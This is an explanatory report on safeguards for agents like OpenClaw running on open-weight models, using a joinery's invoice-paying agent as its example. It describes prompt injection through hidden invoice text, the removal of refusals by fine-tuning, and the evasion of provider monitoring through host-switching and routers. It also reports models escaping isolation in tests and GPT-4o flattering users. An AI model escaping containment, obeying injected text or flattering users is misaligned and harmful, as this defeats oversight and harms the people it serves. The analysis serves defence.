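# Safeguards for autonomous agents that run on open-weight models

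## Open-weight models, agents and the people who run them

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, then carries out the actions the model chooses until the task is complete. An agent can answer mail, edit files, run commands or buy things, and it can keep working unattended. Much of the recent interest in agents that people install themselves comes from OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in November 2025. Half a year later, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) listed it as the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

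OpenClaw and similar programs, such as Hermes Agent from the AI developer Nous Research, work with many language models, including ones that anyone can download and modify. Many safeguards for commercial AI depend on a single company that runs the model, sees the requests sent to it and can block customers who abuse it. When an agent runs on a downloaded model, there may be no such company.

### Open and closed weights

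A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send it requests and receive answers without access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and alter.

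People often call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Open-source software comes with its source code, so that a stranger can rebuild it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most open releases of leading models leave out the training data and the training process, so outsiders can change the finished model but cannot reproduce it. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. For safety, possession of the weights matters more than the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

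A developer cannot take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this irreversibility as a feature of open-weight releases, along with the greater ease of removing their safeguards.

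Many people who download weights then change them, producing a derived model. They do this by further training (fine-tuning), by merging models, or by compressing the weights to fit on smaller hardware. The purpose may be ordinary. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, a guide to connecting OpenClaw to a model on one's own hardware, recommends NVIDIA's compressed variant of Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But Casper and colleagues also describe thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Few people need the skill to do this because, as Tse and colleagues observe, once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and re-released it, ordinary users can download and run the altered version.

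Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless. When the original developer fixes a flaw, a derived model gets the fix only if its maker adopts it.

### From a model to an agent

On its own, a language model only returns text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that a model becomes an agent when other software adds at least a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools for acting on the world. Pirch and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program that runs the loop is the agent software, or harness, and the model it calls to decide each step is the backend model.

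The model and the agent software, or harness, are separate products, often from different makers, and the choice of harness has large effects. On one test of programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model solved 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The harness can also affect safety results. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. The company later reported, from preliminary experiments, that the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products. That figure comes from a single evaluation and would be a poor guide to other agents, but it is a reason to distrust any claim about a model's safety that leaves out the software around it.

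The rest of the discussion uses the following example. The owner of a small joinery wants less paperwork, so he or she installs OpenClaw on an office computer, gives it the password to the firm's mailbox and access to the firm's bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices as they fall due. A timber merchant emails an invoice for 1,450 euros. The agent software passes the text of the email to the backend model, the model replies with a request to make a payment, and the agent software sends the payment order to the bank.

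Several parties are involved in that payment. The developer trained the model. A host, meaning a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access, may have processed the mail, and a router may have passed the request to that host. The owner is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that installs the agent, sets its permissions and keeps it running. The joinery's bookkeeper, who messages the agent to ask whether the timber bill has gone out, is a user, though in a firm this small the operator and the user may well be the same person. The bank and the mail provider are outside services that deal with an account holder and may not know that software is acting in the firm's name.

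### Four ways to run the backend model

Where the model runs determines who besides the operator can see and refuse the agent's requests. Nous Research's setup guide for Hermes Agent, *LLM and Model Providers*, explains how to set up all four usual arrangements.

Moonshot (Kimi), Z.AI (GLM) and DeepSeek sell access to their models through their own APIs. If the joinery uses one of these APIs, the developer receives the text of the firm's mail and can filter requests, slow them down or close the account, much as the provider of a closed model can. But a customer who loses an account for an open-weight model can often get the same model elsewhere.

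Fireworks AI and Together AI host models that others trained. If the joinery uses one of these hosts, the host sees its traffic, the model's developer sees none of it, and any filtering is up to the host.

Routers such as OpenRouter and Hugging Face's Inference Providers each offer many models through one address. Hugging Face's service sends a request to the fastest available host unless the operator names one, and switches automatically when a host fails. An agent's requests may therefore go to one company's machines on Monday and another's on Tuesday, so only the company running the router can see the whole pattern.

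*The operator's own machines.* Programs such as Ollama, LM Studio, llama.cpp and vLLM run a downloaded model on hardware the operator controls, so no outside company sees what the agent sends to the model. The operator usually has to use a smaller model, however. For a graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, NVIDIA recommends models of 9 or 12 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models need more computing power than a joinery has. *Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, warns that smaller and older models are markedly easier to steer with hostile text. An operator who runs a model locally to keep the firm's mail from outside companies may therefore end up with an agent that is easier to mislead through mail from strangers.

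Operators can change any of these choices later. In Hermes Agent, an operator who has set up several connections can use a single command mid-session to switch between a model on the office computer and one reached through a router.

### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Every copy of the model includes these model-level safeguards, but someone who has the weights can remove them by training the model further.

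Other safeguards operate where the model is served. These provider-side safeguards include input and output filters, rate limits, identity checks and account bans. An operator who serves the model at home is also the provider, so these safeguards exist only if the operator sets them up. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but, as Casper and colleagues note, anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Developers who publish weights keep direct control over only the training safeguards.

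Operators can also place safeguards around the agent. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Permission rules determine which actions the agent may take freely and which need a person's approval. Gertler and colleagues insist on separating the two because either can fail while the other works. At the joinery, for example, a sandbox that lets the agent contact only the mail server and the bank would not stop a wrong payment, because that payment also goes to the bank. Pirch and colleagues recommend designing these safeguards on the assumption that the model is completely untrustworthy, and giving each tool only the authority its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

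By default, most of OpenClaw's chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, according to its *Security* page. But the sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, and the agent runs commands on its host machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the lack of approval prompts as an intentional convenience for a single trusted operator.

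Finally, the services an agent acts on can have their own safeguards. The joinery's bank can cap daily transfers or require a second confirmation for a new payee. The bank applies these rules to the account, so they hold whichever model or agent software the joinery uses.

### Error, hijacking and direction by the operator

Risk frameworks often divide harms into accidents and misuse, as Tse and colleagues do. Agents require a further distinction, because an outsider can misuse an agent whose operator means well.

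An agent may make a mistake and do something nobody intended. For example, the joinery's agent might read a payment reminder as a new invoice and pay the timber merchant twice.

An attacker may also hijack the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, which security researchers also call indirect prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to send this week's payments to a different account. OpenClaw's documentation stresses that even if only the operator can message the agent, any email, web page or attachment can carry such instructions. Newer models resist them better. The same documentation cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% of those against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. But it adds that human attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten leading defences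 more than 80% of the time.

The operator may also direct the harm, in which case the agent is working as its operator intends. For example, the joinery's owner could be a fraudster who tells the agent to study the mailbox, imitate real suppliers and send false invoices to other firms.

A safeguard that suits one of these cases can be useless in another:

| Safeguard | Agent pays the same bill twice | Hidden text diverts a payment | Owner orders false invoices |
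|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal (in the weights) | No effect: the request looks harmless | Some models resist; none does so reliably | May work, until the owner switches to a derived model without refusals |
| Filter or account ban (serving point) | No effect | May catch familiar attacks | May work at a developer or host; absent on the owner's machines |
| Sandbox (around the agent) | No effect: the bank is a permitted address | Can protect other files, but not the payment | No effect: the owner sets the boundary |
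| Owner's approval of each payment (around the agent) | Works if the owner checks | Works if the owner notices the new account | No effect: the owner approves |
| Limits at the bank or mail provider (outside services) | Caps the loss | Caps the loss, and may flag a new payee | The mail provider can suspend the mailbox |

### Who can switch a control off

The last column of the table differs so much from the others because whoever installs a control can remove it. A cooperative operator wants the agent to stay within limits, but an uncooperative one does not and can change every setting. According to OpenClaw's documentation, anyone who can change the program's configuration files counts as a trusted operator, and its approval prompts are "guardrails for operator intent". The program also marks text from outside as untrusted before the model reads it. The documentation names the setting that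 turns this off for incoming Gmail and advises against changing it. These controls help an honest owner, but they do not protect the firms that receive a dishonest owner's false invoices. A stricter default would not protect them either, because the program is open source and the owner could delete the few lines of code that enforce it.

When an operator won't cooperate, the controls that matter are the ones other parties hold, and how many of these exist depends on how the model is deployed. A developer that serves its own model may notice the false invoices and close the account. The fraudster can then move to a less watchful host, or download the weights and run the model without one. In that case, the remaining safeguards are mostly the mail provider, the banks and the victims' own caution. Tse and colleagues do see some obstacle here, because running and altering the largest models takes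 money and expertise. However, a fraudster doesn't need the largest model to write a plausible invoice.

Whether an operator wants a safeguard depends more on the harm it prevents than on who the operator is. A fraudster doesn't want the agent to pay a supplier twice or obey a stranger's hidden text, and may sandbox it carefully. An honest owner, on the other hand, can let safeguards lapse. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many permission requests start granting them without reading. An owner who clicks "yes" forty times a day loses most of the benefit of the control, even though it is still in place.

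## Connecting agent software to an open or derived model

Almost everything the joinery's owner sets up, from the approval prompts to the bank password, is part of the agent software. That software connects to the backend model at a single point, so an operator can replace the model in a few minutes and keep the rest. Pirch and colleagues use one short algorithm to describe how OpenClaw and similar agents work, and it shows where the model connects.

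### The running loop

In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
wait for an event e
system prompt = f(identity, relevant memory, tools, skills, session context)
messages = [system prompt, e]
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    x = model(messages)
    add x to messages
    if x is a tool call: run the tool and add its result to messages
    if the task is finished: leave the loop
send the reply, then wait for the next event
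```

The software spends most of its time on the first line. An event can be a chat message, a signal from another web service or a timer running out. A component called the gateway receives incoming messages and rejects those from senders the operator has not approved. Suppose the gateway accepts a message from the bookkeeper, who asks the agent to pay the timber bill.

The software now assembles the system prompt, a block of text that describes the model's task and what it can do. The function *f* combines the agent's identity (its name, its manner, the owner's preferences), relevant passages from memory, descriptions of the available tools and skills, and the recent conversation. At the joinery, one tool description would specify that a payment needs a payee, an account number and an amount.

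The software first sends the model a list of two messages, the system prompt and the bookkeeper's message. The model's first reply will probably be a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search, adds the invoice to the list and sends the whole list again. The second reply is a request to pay 1,450 euros. The software makes the payment, adds the bank's confirmation and sends the list a third time. The third reply states that the bill is paid and contains no tool request, so the loop ends and the gateway delivers the reply. If every reply contains a tool request, the loop ends when it reaches the maximum number of steps.

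The backend appears only in the line `x = model(messages)`. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software must resend the `messages` list at every step. Whoever serves the model therefore receives relevant parts of the agent's memory as well as the mail. A different model can also take over mid-task, because the list contains what it needs to continue.

The invoice, written by a stranger, is in the same list as the owner's instructions. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mix trusted and untrusted text like this, which is how hidden instructions can reach the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software checks a tool call before running it by comparing the model's arguments with the tool's schema, a description of the fields the tool accepts and the type of each. This check would stop a payment whose amount was a word, but would allow a payment to a thief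 if the account number had the right number of digits.

### Timers, memory and skills

A chatbot runs much the same loop when it uses tools, but it waits for someone to type. Timers let an agent start work unprompted. On first setup, OpenClaw creates a scheduled job named "Proactive check", which wakes the agent every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, each job has its own schedule, instructions and private notes, which the agent may update. A check that finds nothing worth reporting can end without a message, so the owner may not see most of the agent's activity without opening the run history.

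An agent can also use a different model for each job. The joinery's agent, for example, might answer the bookkeeper with one model and go through the mailbox at night with a cheaper one.

Hermes Agent offers two kinds of timer, which Nous Research describes in *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. A heartbeat adds a recurring instruction to an existing conversation, while a cron job (named after the Unix scheduler) starts a fresh session each time. The choice affects security because a heartbeat inherits everything already in the conversation, including any hostile text the agent has read there, while a fresh session inherits only what the agent has stored elsewhere.

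Agents usually store memory in plain text files. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep long-term lessons separate from daily notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the software condenses the conversation when it approaches that limit. Hermes Agent may save facts to memory just before this happens, and errors can become permanent at this stage. If the agent reads a misleading email in January and wrongly notes that the timber merchant has changed banks, it may still act on that note in March.

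Skills extend what an agent can do. A skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools, and it may include extra programs. Pirch and colleagues counted over a million skills in online marketplaces. They note that the model decides at each step which tool to use, so a skill for paying invoices, for example, does not fix the sequence of actions. The same skill can therefore produce different tool calls under different models, and an owner who has seen it work well with one model has not tested it with others.

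### The address, the format and the name

Agent software can work with hundreds of models because most model servers accept requests in a format copied from OpenAI's API. A request contains the model's name, a list of messages and descriptions of the tools. The reply contains either text or a structured tool call, with the tool's name and arguments in labelled fields. Moonshot's service accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and vLLM, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp can accept requests in OpenAI's format on a private computer.

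What the operator has to supply is correspondingly little. Suppose the joinery has been using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, through Moonshot's API, and the owner decides to move to Qwen3.6 27B, running in LM Studio on the office computer. These are the entries that matter in OpenClaw's settings file:

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the server | Moonshot's API | The office computer, port 1234 |
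| Request format | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| Access key | Issued by Moonshot | Any placeholder |
| Model name | `moonshot/kimi-k3` | `lmstudio/qwen/qwen3.6-27b` |

Many operators never see the file. OpenClaw's *Providers via models.providers (custom/base URL)* lists ready-made connections to Moonshot, MiniMax and the common local servers, with the usual addresses filled in. In March 2026, as Anthropic was limiting the use of its subscriptions in such agents, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) told affected users that they could switch to an open model on a hosting service or on their own hardware, and suggested that they ask a coding agent to make the change.

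### One payment, two models

Before the switch, OpenClaw sends the message list to Moonshot. Kimi K3 writes a payment request in the notation it learned for tool calls, and Moonshot's server translates it into the common format: the name of the payment tool, the merchant's name and account number, and the amount, 1,450 euros. Moonshot can inspect both the message list and the model's reply. OpenClaw checks the arguments, applies the owner's approval rule, sends the order to the bank with the stored password, and adds the confirmation to the message list.

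After the switch, OpenClaw sends the same list to LM Studio, a program on the office computer. Qwen writes tool calls in its own notation, which LM Studio translates, so OpenClaw receives the same tool name and arguments as before. Every later step is identical, including what the bank sees.

The agent's permissions, schedule, memory, skills and credentials stay in the agent software when the model changes, so the new model has the same authority as the old one. If an owner turned off payment approvals after three good months with Kimi K3 and then switches to Qwen, Qwen can also make payments without approval, even though the owner never decided to trust it with that.

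A model's refusals and resistance to hijacking come from its weights, so they do not carry over when agent software switches to another model. The old provider's filters do not carry over either, and OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that local models come without them. OpenClaw-style programs usually put safety instructions in the system prompt, and these remain after the switch. But as Pirch and colleagues point out, only the model applies these instructions, so their effect depends on the model.

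A cooperative operator should therefore review the agent's permissions whenever the backend changes. The same arrangement helps the fraudster who sends false invoices, because the agent keeps its mailbox access, its schedule and its notes on which firms have paid when it switches to a local model.

Sometimes the software switches models automatically. Both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent let the operator name fallback models for when the first choice fails. One of OpenClaw's sample configurations has Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model and a local model as the first fallback. If Anthropic's service returns an error, the local model may handle the next invoice, with the same access to the bank.

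### Where the fit is poor

Servers that use the common format still differ in many small ways. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes 24 compatibility settings for servers that depart from the format, for example by encoding tool-call arguments differently or by rejecting certain parts of a schema.

Tool calls cause the most trouble, because every model family has its own notation and the server needs a parser that can read it. For instance, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a command for serving Kimi K3 that names a parser written for that model. With the wrong parser, a request to pay the timber merchant reaches OpenClaw as ordinary text, which OpenClaw generally does not execute. The exception is one bracketed notation that some local models use, which OpenClaw executes if the name exactly matches a tool available at that moment. In other cases, OpenClaw may prompt the model to repeat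 the call in the correct format, or log a warning.

OpenClaw's developers also advise against the obvious shortcut of using a small program to turn any model output that resembles a tool call into a real one. This is good advice because models often quote what they have read. If a model quoted an email containing a payment command, the program could make the payment.

Other mismatches concern the model's input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, explains that Moonshot trained the model on conversations that included its own earlier reasoning. The agent software must send that reasoning back with each request. If it removes the reasoning to save space, the model receives a kind of input it was not trained on. Context windows also differ in size. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens (words and word fragments), whereas OpenClaw's ready-made local setups use 64,000.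 A long conversation that fits in the first must lose most of its detail to fit in the second.

Small models can get stuck repeating themselves, so OpenClaw monitors long outputs from models with fewer than 34 billion parameters and stops the request when repetition dominates. Its developers caution that a model that answers a short test question may still fail a full agent task, which has a long prompt and many tools. When OpenClaw installs a local model itself, it tests the model with a real tool call before making it the default.

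A less visible limit is that developers now train models together with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note. Moonshot recommends its own harness, Kimi Code, for Kimi K3, but its figures suggest that the loss from using another can be small. On the DeepSWE programming test, the model scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, an outside harness. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it scored 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 72.9 in Kimi Code.

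The older results that Gertler and colleagues collected show much larger gaps. For example, on a test of reproducing scientific results, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for that test and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. The most likely explanation is that the quality of the harness mattered more there than its match with the model. All of these tests cover coding or research, so good scores across several coding harnesses are only weak evidence of how well a model would pay invoices or answer mail in OpenClaw.

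### Derived models

The maker of a harness can also adapt a model to its own product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its Composer model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor's later training shapes what Composer does and refuses, so a safety test of Kimi K2.5 would not reliably show how Composer behaves.

The original Kimi K2.5 is still sold elsewhere. OpenClaw's list of connections includes it through Moonshot and through Volcano Engine and BytePlus, two cloud services of the Chinese company ByteDance. The same weights can therefore reach users through several sellers, or inside a product with a different name.

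The group QuantTrio offers *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed model derived from Kimi K3 that stores most parameters at about 2.5 bits each so that it can run on cheaper machines. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Local models* warned that heavy compression, like small model size, raises the risk of hijacking.

The agent software cannot tell from its settings file which weights it is using. It requests a model from the server by name, and whoever runs the server chooses which weights that name refers to. A copy of Qwen with its refusals removed connects exactly as the original does. A cooperative operator can guard against a mix-up by downloading the model from the developer's own page and recording the version, but an uncooperative operator may have chosen the altered copy on purpose.

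### How much hardware a model needs

A computer that runs a model must hold its weights in fast memory, usually on graphics cards, so the number of parameters largely determines the cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which Moonshot publishes in a format of four bits each. With eight bits to a byte, the weights need

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out graphics cards, measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, and its competitor Runpod puts the average at about 4.49 bits per parameter. Part of the difference comes from the format, which stores an extra eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 numbers, bringing the total to 4.25 bits per number. The rest presumably comes from parts of the model that use more precise numbers. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi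 K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 specialised blocks, called experts, and sends each token through 16 of them, so it uses only 104 billion of its parameters per token. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may go through a different 16.

vLLM's developers say the simplest way to run the model is on eight of NVIDIA's B300 cards or eight of AMD's MI355X cards. Either set has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, at 288 gigabytes per card, which leaves room for the message list. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $1,726 a day. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 older H100 cards for $64 an hour. QuantTrio's compressed version fits on eight H200s.

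These prices explain why few small firms would run such a model themselves. OpenClaw's catalogue lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens, and at that rate a day's rent at Runpod would buy about 575 million input tokens. A host can spread the rent over thousands of customers, but the joinery has only one agent, which sits idle most of the day.

Among smaller models, Qwen3.6 27B takes up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits, and NVIDIA recommends it for its consumer cards with 24 gigabytes or more. Hardware expectations have changed quickly. OpenClaw's guide used to recommend spending about $30,000 on hardware for comfortable use and described a single 24-gigabyte card as suitable only for lighter prompts. The current version has dropped that advice, and the smallest model that OpenClaw installs automatically needs about 8 gigabytes of memory.

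The fraudster, who does not need the largest model, can therefore run one on an ordinary desktop computer.

### Which models people connect

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens each agent program sends and receives through its service. The table shows token counts, in trillions, over about a month in late 2026 and covers only the ten most-used models for each agent. The OpenClaw figures are from OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* and the others are from OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent*.

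| Developer | Models in the top ten | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash | 2.9 | 23.6 |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Upstage | Solar Mini 4 | – | 3.9 |
| Z.AI | GLM 5.3, GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 1.3 |

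The two closed models account for under 2% of OpenClaw's tokens in this table and about 7% of Hermes Agent's. DeepSeek, Z.AI, MiniMax and NVIDIA all publish weights for the model families listed here. Many of the models are fast, inexpensive versions, and Kimi K3 appears in neither top ten. Price probably explains much of this pattern. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported in February 2026 that MiniMax M2.5 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5. An agent that wakes 48 times a day and resends its message list at every step uses many input tokens.

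OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* covers only public programs that opt in to tracking, so the table does not show what agents in general run on. Programs opt in by adding their name to each request, and OpenClaw omits its name when the operator connects through a custom address. The table also leaves out agents whose model runs on the operator's own machine or whose operator reaches it directly through Moonshot, Anthropic or OpenAI, and people who want a closed model have less need for a router.

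Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. In 2025, Willison published a month of token counts for his own program in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*. A small Qwen model led with 480 million tokens, compared with 32 million for the runner-up, and he suspected that a single user accounted for the lead. Free offers distort the counts further. Gülen noted that two coding tools had recently been offering MiniMax M2.5 free when it reached first place on OpenRouter in February 2026.

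The figures show that these agents use open-weight models heavily, at tens of trillions of tokens a month through one router. They don't measure how many agents run on a model that no outside company serves.

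## Safeguards that depend on one provider

Provider-side safeguards are the protections that whoever serves a model applies to its traffic and customers. They can be strong, but several depend on customers having nowhere else to go if they lose access.

### How the safeguards work

Many providers filter traffic with classifiers, which are usually small models that sort text into categories. One classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the customer. Microsoft applies such filters by default to the text models it hosts. They check requests and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and block anything rated medium severity or worse. They also check requests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's rules, and answers for copyrighted text and code. The default categories don't include fraud,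 and a politely worded fake invoice doesn't fall under any of the others.

A provider can ban a customer, rather than filter text, by revoking the secret key that identifies the customer's programs. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one such ban. Ajay Agarwal, of the auditing group Anzen Research, had been testing what models know about dangerous biology, and OpenAI revoked the key for "prohibitive biological use" within about two days of the first test. The logs showed no answer that OpenAI had refused or cut short for this reason. A ban stops future requests, but the customer keeps every answer already received.

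One account may also serve many people, for example the users of an app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends, but does not require, that customers send a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that one person's misuse is less likely to interrupt service for the rest.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Microsoft scores customers on how often their traffic triggers the classifiers, how severe the content is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Another AI model usually reviews the flagged traffic, and Microsoft employees may read it when the automatic review is inconclusive. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. This method is more likely than a filter to catch the fraudster, because three hundred false invoices in the names of different suppliers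 look suspicious together even though each one looks ordinary.

A provider can also look for patterns across accounts. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, Google may break prompts into "shingles" and analyse how customers use the model, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Shingles are short, overlapping runs of text that engineers commonly compare to find near-identical documents. Comparing them could also link two accounts that send the same fraudulent letter.

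Rate limits cap how much a customer can use in a given period. Providers often set them to share out scarce computing power, but they also slow down a spam campaign or an agent stuck in a loop.

Finally, a provider can change or withdraw a model. Customers' programs request a model by name, so when OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version in 2025, those programs received the older version without any action by the customers. Google Cloud scheduled three Gemini 2.5 models for retirement on 16 October 2026. That was a routine decision, but a provider could withdraw a dangerous model in the same way.

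### Four conditions

These safeguards rest on four conditions:

- The traffic passes through the provider. Otherwise there is nothing to filter or count.
- The provider can tell users apart. Otherwise it cannot ban one of them or recognise a pattern in what one of them does.
- The provider can change what it serves. Otherwise it cannot repair a model or withdraw it.
- A blocked user cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Otherwise a block only moves the misuse to another service.

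A closed model that only its developer sells comes close to meeting all four, although a banned customer may manage to open a new account. Publishing the weights undermines the last condition wherever the model runs. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at the same price. The other three conditions depend on how the operator reaches the model:

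| Safeguard | Developer's own API | Another company's host | Router | Operator's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Work: the developer handles every message | Depend on the host: it handles every message but may run no filter | Uneven: the filter changes with the host that gets the request | Absent unless the operator adds one: no outside company handles the messages |
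| Account bans | Partial: the account closes, but others sell the same model | Partial, for the same reason | Stronger: the router can cut a customer off from all its hosts, though not from other services | None: there is no account to close |
| Pattern detection | Works on the developer's own traffic | Works if the host keeps enough records | Weak: each host may see only a share of the traffic | None: nobody else collects the traffic |
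| Rate limits | Partial: the customer can buy more capacity elsewhere | Partial, for the same reason | Weak at a single host: other hosts can take the overflow | None, except the speed of the hardware |
| Model updates | Work: the next request goes to the new version | Depend on the host installing the new version | Uneven: hosts may run different versions | Work only if the operator downloads the new version |
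| Withdrawal of a model | Partial: the developer's service ends, but copies remain | Partial: one host can drop the model while others keep it | Partial: the router can delist it, but hosts can sell it directly | No effect: the operator keeps the files |

A cooperative operator can make up for some of the gaps in the last column, for example by running a filter on the office computer, but the fraudster has no reason to do so.

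### What hosts of open models filter and record

*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people who work on policy, states a common view in its title but allows for exceptions when a cloud company hosts the model. These exceptions matter because many agents reach open-weight models through hosts. A host handles the traffic, knows its customers and controls which version it runs, so it can apply nearly every safeguard that a closed provider can, if it chooses to.

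When Microsoft began hosting DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, in early 2025, it turned on its content filter by default and let customers opt out. For the models it sells directly, Microsoft now accepts requests to loosen the filters or abuse monitoring only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. A small firm like the joinery would probably have to accept the standard settings.

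According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from this rule. Open models on Bedrock may still be checked, however. In an April 2026 version of the page, AWS reserved the right to run its classifiers on any company's models, including ones that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock, so a derived model can face a filter that its maker did not choose.

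Google also monitors some closed models more closely. Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and four families of GPT models, and keeps them for up to 30 days. For Google's own ordinary models, it may log a customer's prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious, and it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement by default. OpenRouter lists the open-weight models on Google's cloud among the services that may keep traffic to prevent abuse, so they get some monitoring too.

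Part of the difference arises because the closed models under the strictest rules are also among the most capable, and part because the developer of a closed model can set conditions for any company that hosts it. For example, Anthropic requires Google's customers to share their Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic with it for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's models also keep their filters when Google hosts them, and Google adds a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, as Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains.

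The developer of an open-weight model has less to bargain with, but it can still use the licence. Willison reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over any twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could make filtering a term of these agreements. It probably does not do so as a rule, because Agarwal lists no filter in front of K3 at Together AI, a large host that advertises Moonshot's full range of models.

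Together AI's written rules are stricter than its filtering. Its terms of service forbid material that is obscene or encourages crime, and they allow the company to monitor use and to suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm. False invoices break these rules. But any customer can choose "zero data retention", and Together then doesn't store requests or answers after processing them. If the fraudster had chosen this option and a victim complained a month later, Together would have no text to check.

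The same terms forbid customers from sending Together "any financial or medical information of any nature", and list personal bank account numbers as an example of sensitive data. The joinery's agent would probably break this rule the first time it handled an invoice. An honest owner who moves to a new host should read its terms before connecting the agent to the firm's mail.

### One agent, several hosts

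A router makes patterns harder for any one host to see. If the fraudster sends 350 false invoices through a router that spreads them evenly over seven hosts, each host handles only 50. Real routers don't divide traffic so evenly, but Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Inference Providers* advertises more than 15 hosts behind one address, all available with a single key.

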